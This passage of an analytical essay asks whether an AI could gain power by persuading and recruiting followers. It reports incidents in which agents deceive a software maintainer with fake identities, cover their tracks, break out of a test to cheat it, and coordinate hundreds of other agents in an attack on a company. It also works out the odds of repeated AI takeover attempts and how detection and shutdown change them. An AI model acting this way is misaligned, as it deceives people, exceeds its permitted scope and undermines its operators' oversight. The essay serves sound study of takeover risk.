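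A later paper, *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020), tried to estimate how much each leader had contributed to growth, and found that few had a statistically significant effect. This is compatible with the earlier result, because growth data may show that some leaders matter much more than others without showing which ones. But it means a country's growth is poor evidence of its leader's ability.

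Jones and Olken also studied assassinations, in *Hit or Miss?* (2009). They compared attempts that killed the leader with attempts that failed, because a country where someone tries to kill the leader is probably in trouble already and can't fairly be compared with a peaceful one. Whether a bullet hits an artery or passes an inch to one side is mostly chance, so the two groups of countries should otherwise be similar. They found 298 attempts between 1875 and 2004, and 59 succeeded. A country was about 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy after an autocrat was killed than after a failed attempt. The assassinations also affected how intense small conflicts became.

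An inch or a few minutes of luck can decide who rules, and under an autocracy, who rules makes a real difference. This makes an AI with great power more worrying, because its particular aims would matter a great deal. But both studies begin with people who were already in office, so they don't show how likely a talented outsider is to gain power.

### Does greater intelligence bring greater power?

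The strong conclusion could still hold despite all this if enough extra ability could overcome bad luck. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, doubts that it would. She is discussing intelligence in general, which includes persuasion.

She argues that intelligence helps people gain power, but so do money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty, and she knows of no reason why intelligence should eventually outweigh all the others. Elephants are much cleverer than gnats but do not rule them. Mensa, a society for people with very high IQs, has little influence in the world. She cites estimates that someone with an IQ of 130 earns very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ, which is useful but does not bring much power. Elected politicians are only slightly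 cleverer than average.

Grace argues that human ability varies widely in at least some skills, in response to the objection that people have such similar ability that comparing them tells us little about an AI far above them all. In chess, the best and worst players are about 2,000 points apart on the Elo rating scale, which may be as large as the gap between an amateur and someone moving pieces at random.

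These comparisons are suggestive, but most measure the wrong thing. An IQ test doesn't measure whether someone can win over a hostile committee, and earnings are a poor measure of power. Many clever people also don't want to rule, which may be part of why Mensa lacks influence. A fairer test would compare people who all wanted power and differed in political skill, but Grace has no such data.

Her second argument is that people owe much of what they can do to other people. She imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean, because he can use what millions of other people have discovered and trade with them. Similarly, the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John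 von Neumann among them. So Grace does not expect one AI somewhat cleverer than a person to match what a whole society can do.

But she also thinks that AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and coordinating with each other, the advantages she says matter most. However, they might lack a place in society. People could refuse to let them own property, vote or hold office, and the money from their work might go to their owners.

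Grace also considers headroom, meaning how much better than humans anything could be at a given task. Noughts and crosses has none, because a careful adult already never loses. Persuasion may have more, but people adapt to it. She imagines that much better advertisements would soon meet much better resistance, and that brilliant AI prosecutors would face equally brilliant AI defence lawyers.

One of her imagined futures closely resembles Ord's argument. In it, AI systems speak extremely well and nobody can stop them from talking, but they own nothing and most people distrust them. People are always at risk of handing them power anyway, because the systems claim to be an oppressed minority. The systems fail mainly because people widely understand that they seek power for pointless ends. If fewer people understood this, the systems might be eloquent enough to gain power.

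Grace thinks existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she cannot see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

### What luck does to the two conclusions

Luck barely weakens the modest conclusion, which needs only one example of success. Hitler's rise still shows what can happen, even if he was lucky that Papen lied and Schleicher lost heart. Luck would weaken the conclusion only if an AI without a body could not have the same kind of luck, but a president's mistake or a rival's weakness could help an AI as easily as a person.

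Luck is a much bigger problem for the strong conclusion, which is about what would probably happen. Trotsky and Bryan were skilled persuaders and lost. Hitler had the same skill throughout 1932 and was losing ground at the end of the year. If someone with this ability can become chancellor or fade into obscurity depending on what a few other people do in one month, then we can't infer from ability alone that a person will probably succeed.

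### Trying many times

The best reply is that an AI might not need good odds. Unlike a human agitator, who has one life, it could run many copies of itself and try repeatedly in many places.

Suppose there are 100 attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, and they are independent, so the result of one has no effect on the others. Each attempt fails with probability 0.99, so all 100 fail with probability 0.99^100, which is about 0.37. The chance of at least one success is about 63%.

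This calculation assumes that failures cost nothing. Suppose instead that each failure has a 10% chance of ending all further attempts, perhaps because someone notices and shuts the system down. Call the total chance of ever succeeding *S*. The first attempt succeeds with probability 0.01. If it fails, which has probability 0.99, there is a 0.9 chance that the AI can try again, and it is then back where it started, with the same chance *S*. So:

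*S* = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.9 × *S*

This gives *S* = 0.01 / 0.109, or about 9%. The AI gets about nine attempts on average before it succeeds or is stopped, and nine attempts at 1% each come to about 9%. Planning more than twenty attempts hardly helps, because twenty already give it a chance of about 8% and it will rarely get to make the rest.

The result depends heavily on how dangerous a failure is:

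| Chance that a failure ends all further attempts | Chance of success with 100 planned attempts | Chance of success with no limit on attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63% | Almost certain |
| 1% | 44% | 50% |
| 10% | 9% | 9% |
| 50% | 2% | 2% |

Some human leaders got another try after failing. Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte attempted coups in 1836 and 1840, and both failed badly. The government exiled him after the first and sentenced him to life in prison after the second, but he escaped, won the presidential election of 1848, and seized power in a coup three years later. Hitler's coup failed in 1923, but he became chancellor in 1933. Their failures made both men better known, so a failed attempt can even raise the chance that the next one succeeds.

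The assumption of independence fits copies of one AI system badly, because they would share the same flaws, and whatever defeats one may well defeat them all. Suppose there is a 10% chance that people have some weakness the system can exploit, in which case each attempt works 10% of the time. Otherwise no attempt works. A single attempt still has a 1% chance overall, but 100 attempts now have only about a 10% chance of at least one success, because there is a 90% chance that none of them can work. Approaching different people in different countries would make the attempts more independent, though the copies would still share the same flaws.

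Copies of an AI system are also easier to stop together than people are. When the French government imprisoned Louis-Napoleon, it did not stop any other ambitious prince. A company that caught one copy of its system seeking power could shut down or retrain every copy it controlled, though not copies that someone had stolen or that had escaped onto other computers. A failed attempt that looked like an ordinary error might not alert anyone.

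Timing matters too. If 100 copies tried at once, as they might with fraudulent video calls, the 63% figure would apply again as long as the attempts were independent. It is harder to see how this would work for winning a national following, because that took Hitler more than a decade, and such a long effort would give people many chances to notice.

The chance of success might also change from one attempt to the next. Copies could tell each other what had worked, making each attempt better than the last. But people would learn too, and would probably be more suspicious after the first widely reported attempt.

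The simple calculation fits different AI systems from different companies better than copies of one system, because different systems have different weaknesses and no single company can switch them all off. The example of the 10,000 agitators is therefore more worrying when applied to them. If each agitator has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of taking power, any given agitator will almost certainly fail, but there is about a 63% chance that at least one will succeed, which is the risk that matters to the people who would have to live under a conqueror.

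It still matters how many systems try to take power. Grace argues that AI systems which together were only slightly more capable than von Neumann probably could not take over the world, while systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could. But she says it also depends on how much of their thinking goes towards taking power rather than the work people gave them. If a company runs a million copies of a system to answer customers' questions and none of them is seeking power, they add nothing to the number of attempts.

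## What AI systems have got people to believe and do

Historians can only estimate how a ruler's words affected people, but researchers can test the effect of an AI system's words by having a model talk to some people and not to others, then comparing the two groups. They have found large effects on opinions and on some actions, though every action they asked for required little of the participants.

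### Contests with debaters and fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with people who persuade others for a living or in competitions. Its four experiments ran between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion in nearly 19,000 typed conversations.

In the first three experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. As a baseline, other people chatted with an AI about something non-political.

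The human persuaders ranged from ordinary members of the public to 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The AI still beat every group:

| Human persuaders | How far they shifted opinions | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
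| 87 top performers from an earlier persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers from a fundraising firm | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI shifted opinions by about 13 points. Of the people who started out opposed to a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. Hackenburg and colleagues also looked at each human persuader separately and found none reliably better than the AI.

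The coached debaters spent eight hours using a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Afterwards they made about 50% more factual claims, but the gain in persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance.

In the fourth experiment, each person received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, compared with a non-political chat. Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model made by Anthropic, increased it by 21.3 pence.

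### Why the AI won

The AI seems to have won by writing faster. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Groups of persuaders who made more claims changed people's minds more, whether they were humans or AI systems.

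People who compare a future AI to Hitler usually have a different skill in mind. A crowd hears a speech only as fast as someone can speak it, so an AI on the radio or the telephone would lose much of the advantage it has in typed conversation. It might have other advantages there, but these experiments did not measure them.

Earlier research had also suggested that information matters. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade, or telling it to argue with facts and evidence, increased its persuasiveness more than using a bigger model or tailoring messages to each person.

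But the information was often wrong. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the chatbots that gave people the most information also gave them the most misinformation. David Rand, one of the researchers, told the magazine, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". A more likely explanation is that a model that has to keep producing factual claims runs out of accurate ones.

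*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which chatbots argued for one of the two leading candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The chatbots changed people's preferences by more than video advertisements usually do. In the American experiment, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved Trump supporters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The effects in Canada and Poland were about 10 points. In all three countries, the chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more false claims.

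In the contests with debaters, the people being persuaded were bad at noticing false claims. Whether they felt lied to had almost no connection with the share of the persuader's claims that were false. False claims were also about as persuasive as true ones.

### How long the effects lasted

Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the change in voters' preferences remained more than a month later. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up after a longer gap. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 people from their first three experiments rated the same proposals again. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. People from the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and those who had talked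 to the AI no longer gave detectably more.

An effect of 2 points could matter in a close election, but a ruler needs followers who stay loyal for years. The Gauleiter who backed Hitler in December 1932 had worked with him through several bad elections. But Hitler did not rely on a single conversation with them, and many people now talk to an AI system every day, which would give it many chances to renew a fading effect. Nobody knows yet whether repeated conversations would add up or whether people would get used to them.

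### Rival persuaders, and people who know it is an AI

Each person in these experiments heard from only one persuader on an issue at a time, whereas a voter in an election hears from several. If the effects of opposing persuaders simply added together, two equally good AI systems arguing opposite sides to the same voter would cancel out, since each would move her 13 points. If an AI argued against champion debaters instead, its side would come out about 5 points ahead. An AI's power over opinion therefore depends on how much better it is than its rivals, and on whether they reach the same people.

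Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if everyone had equal access to AI, the companies that build the models would have a great deal of influence, because they could decide which positions their models argue for. The Weimar government had a similar advantage with radio.

It also matters whether people listen. The people in these studies had agreed to take part and were paid for it. Hackenburg and colleagues note that 14 minutes of someone's attention is hard to get outside a paid survey, and that a message's reach can matter more than its persuasiveness.

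An AI seems able to persuade people even when they know it is an AI. The participants in the election experiments knew that an AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), and it still changed their preferences. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

This makes sense if people are judging the argument and not the speaker. Someone can find a statistic about hospital waiting times convincing without caring who typed it. But a promise of protection or a share of the plunder is convincing only if people trust the speaker to keep it, so these results don't show that people would accept an AI's promises. The human persuaders were also strangers, and an AI that is more persuasive than a stranger might still be less persuasive than a friend or a family doctor.

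### From opinions to actions

Rulers need people to act, and changing people's opinions may be a poor way to make them act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested this with 14,779 British adults and eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. An AI talked to people for about seven minutes and asked them to sign. Signing required them to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the campaign. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

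The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. The first experiment tested 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and the second tested eight strategies. Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing in either experiment, though with so few versions they could have missed a moderate one. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways of changing opinions, but it produced the fewest signatures of the eight strategies. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for the best strategy, which combined all the others.

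The AI changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, but it got signatures mainly from people who already did. Nazi radio broadcasts were similarly most effective in places with a long history of antisemitism. An AI might therefore gain followers faster by finding people who already agree with it than by converting people who don't.

But people risk very little by signing a petition or giving away part of a £1 bonus. Jelme crept into an enemy camp to find Temüjin something to drink, and the men of the SA fought in the streets for Hitler. No researcher has asked people to take risks like these in an experiment, and no ethics committee would allow it. The experiments also did not measure obedience, since people could refuse without losing anything, while the policemen in Omsk could not refuse Stalin so easily.

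An AI's success rate in persuading people to take a low-risk action is a poor guide to its success rate for a dangerous one. Imagine a town of 10,000 where a slight increase in willingness would lead 2,000 people to sign a petition but only one to risk prison for the same cause. An AI that made everyone that much more willing would get 2,000 signatures and one recruit. If it did the same with 10 million people, it would get 1,000 recruits. They could do serious damage, though they would be far short of an army, and the AI would have had to approach millions of other people, any of whom might report it.

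### An agent that invented its own supporters

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told the AI systems to persuade people. In July 2026 an AI agent, a system that works through a task on its own over many steps, tried to persuade someone without being told to. At the time, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well seven models could solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network.

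AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of the 122 runs, agents went beyond the test and targeted real people and organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model tried to add malicious code to a public software project. The code needed approval from one of the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, so the agent researched them, created several fake identities, and used these to press one maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered carrying on under a new name.

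The fake supporters worked much like the fake colleagues on the Arup video call, but the Arup criminals also impersonated a real boss and used his authority. The maintainer had no reason to obey a group of strangers. People are also harder to persuade when they can check what they are being asked to accept, and the maintainer could inspect the code before deciding.

AISI's tests were unusual in ways that made this behaviour more likely. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off safeguards against hacking. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the task. AISI is unsure whether the agent knew it was dealing with real people. It found no evidence that the agents caused real harm, but says only human vigilance stopped them in several cases.

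The agent's activity also led to its discovery. AISI's security staff noticed suspicious internet traffic on 28 July and within about an hour had stopped every run of the test, including those in which the agents had done nothing wrong. An AI that plans to keep trying until something works has to account for the risk that one failure can end every agent's attempts.

### Who held the money

An AI might pay people it cannot persuade. In 2023, OpenAI reported an early example from tests of GPT-4 before its release. The model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker then helped. But human testers had set up the exercise and handled the practical side of the hiring, so the model did not find the worker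 or earn the money by itself.

In 2025 Anthropic worked with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, to have a version of Claude called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes its instructions, which began, "You are the owner of a vending machine." Claudius had to choose products, buy them from wholesalers and make a profit, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could also ask Andon Labs staff to do physical work, such as restocking, for an hourly fee.

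Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that Claudius, the AI running the shop, lost money and at one point claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Employees goaded it into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. In this shop, people were often better at getting the AI to do what they wanted than it was at influencing them.

The shop improved quickly. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, more powerful models and better tools had made it profitable by the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025. But people could still manipulate it, and it ran into legal problems. It once offered an employee a job as a security officer for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage.

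Claudius did not own the shop, although it had been told that it did. Anthropic and Andon Labs had set up the business, given Claudius its tools and decided how much it could spend, and they could close the shop whenever they liked. Andon Labs staff restocked the shop because their company was running the experiment. If Claudius had tried to keep the takings for itself, no bank or court would have supported its claim.

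*Project Deal* describes another Anthropic experiment, in which Claude agents represented both the buyers and the sellers for one week in a market for employees' personal belongings. Claude first interviewed people about what they might want to sell, then agents made the deals for them. The agents did all the bargaining, but they had authority only because the employees, who owned the belongings, had agreed to let them negotiate.

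These cases show that people will work for an AI or let it trade for them when a company they trust has arranged it. In Ord's sketch of a takeover, the AI pays people with stolen money, so nobody can cut off its budget by changing their mind. But it would have no trusted company behind it, and would have to find workers who didn't ask where the money came from.

### AI systems as followers

An AI could recruit other AI systems, whereas Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan had to recruit people. AI systems don't need to meet their recruiter in person, have no families to worry about, and can read messages at any hour. In a small example from AISI's tests, one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found and used what it had left.

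A much larger case began at OpenAI in the same month. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs it from the agents' messages and records. Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked on the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises, and each was supposed to work alone. Some of the exercises were impossible by mistake. Agents looking for a way to cheat found they could leave each other messages, and about 1,200 of them joined an unauthorised message board. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

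Within a day the agents had something like a leader. The agent that started the board was running out of computing budget, so it passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same exercise and a much larger budget. The newcomer sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed part of the work on. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found that nine had received work from the newcomer, directly or through other agents. Nobody had appointed it, but other agents had a reason to deal with it because it had the notes and enough budget to keep working after others had stopped.

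But most agents seem to have joined the attack because they wanted the same thing, rather than because a leader told them to. METR looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. In their reasoning, 97 mentioned getting information about how the exercises were scored, or access to the scoring system. Only 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping the others. These counts are rough, because METR used AI systems to classify the reasons and did not have time to check the results carefully.

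The agents also used some persuasion. A few of their experiments could work only if one agent risked failing its own exercise, so recruiters looked for agents that were nearly out of budget, or that believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing an answer they were not supposed to have. When one agent promised to take part and then tried to delay by two hours, another told it that it had nothing left to lose and that the results could save hundreds of others. The reluctant agent appears to have given in. A different agent concluded "Sacrifice rational" after others urged it on, even though it still had a very large budget.

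Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that one agent had to accept "permadeath". The agents gave up their chance of passing a test, and nobody knows whether that was a sacrifice for them in the way that dying for a cause is for a soldier. But the episode shows that one AI can talk another into acting against the goal its operators gave it, which an AI looking for followers would need to do.

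These agents were unusually easy to recruit. They were copies of a few similar models working on similar exercises, and many had the same reason to cheat. METR noticed that the agents often understood very short messages at once, perhaps because they had so much in common. An AI might have more trouble recruiting systems that another company had trained to do other things.

Because the agents were similar, they also made the same mistake. They had worked out early on how to produce the right answers, but they believed a scoring system would read the record of their work and reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have handed in their answers and passed. Instead, hundreds of them attacked a company for information they did not need.

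Few agents objected to the attack. Many recognised that it was outside their task, and some wondered whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. METR describes one agent that called the activity malicious and decided not to take part. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in, while de Gaulle's conscripts were much less willing to go along with the generals in Algiers.

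The agents also had trouble knowing who was giving orders. On 13 July one admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and triggered something it had not meant to. Some agents then began signing their messages with cryptographic keys, the same kind of proof that Satoshi Nakamoto could have used. At least 19 agents published keys, though one seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. A valid signature could show that two messages came from the same agent without showing that the agent had any right to give orders.

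The agents' organisation collapsed faster than it had formed. Early on 12 July a large share of them stopped running at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack. METR thinks an outside process probably shut them down, but does not know why. Activity on the board dropped sharply, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. A human movement that lost its leaders overnight would still have its members, but these agents depended on OpenAI's computers to keep running. They would have been harder to stop if they had copied themselves onto other computers, but METR's investigation did not find that they had.

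AI followers, like an AI leader, have no bodies. Seven hundred agents could break into a company's computers in a weekend, but they could not have guarded its offices. They could do much of the office work that Stalin's Secretariat did. An AI with enough such followers would still need people for physical work, but might need far fewer than any earlier ruler did.
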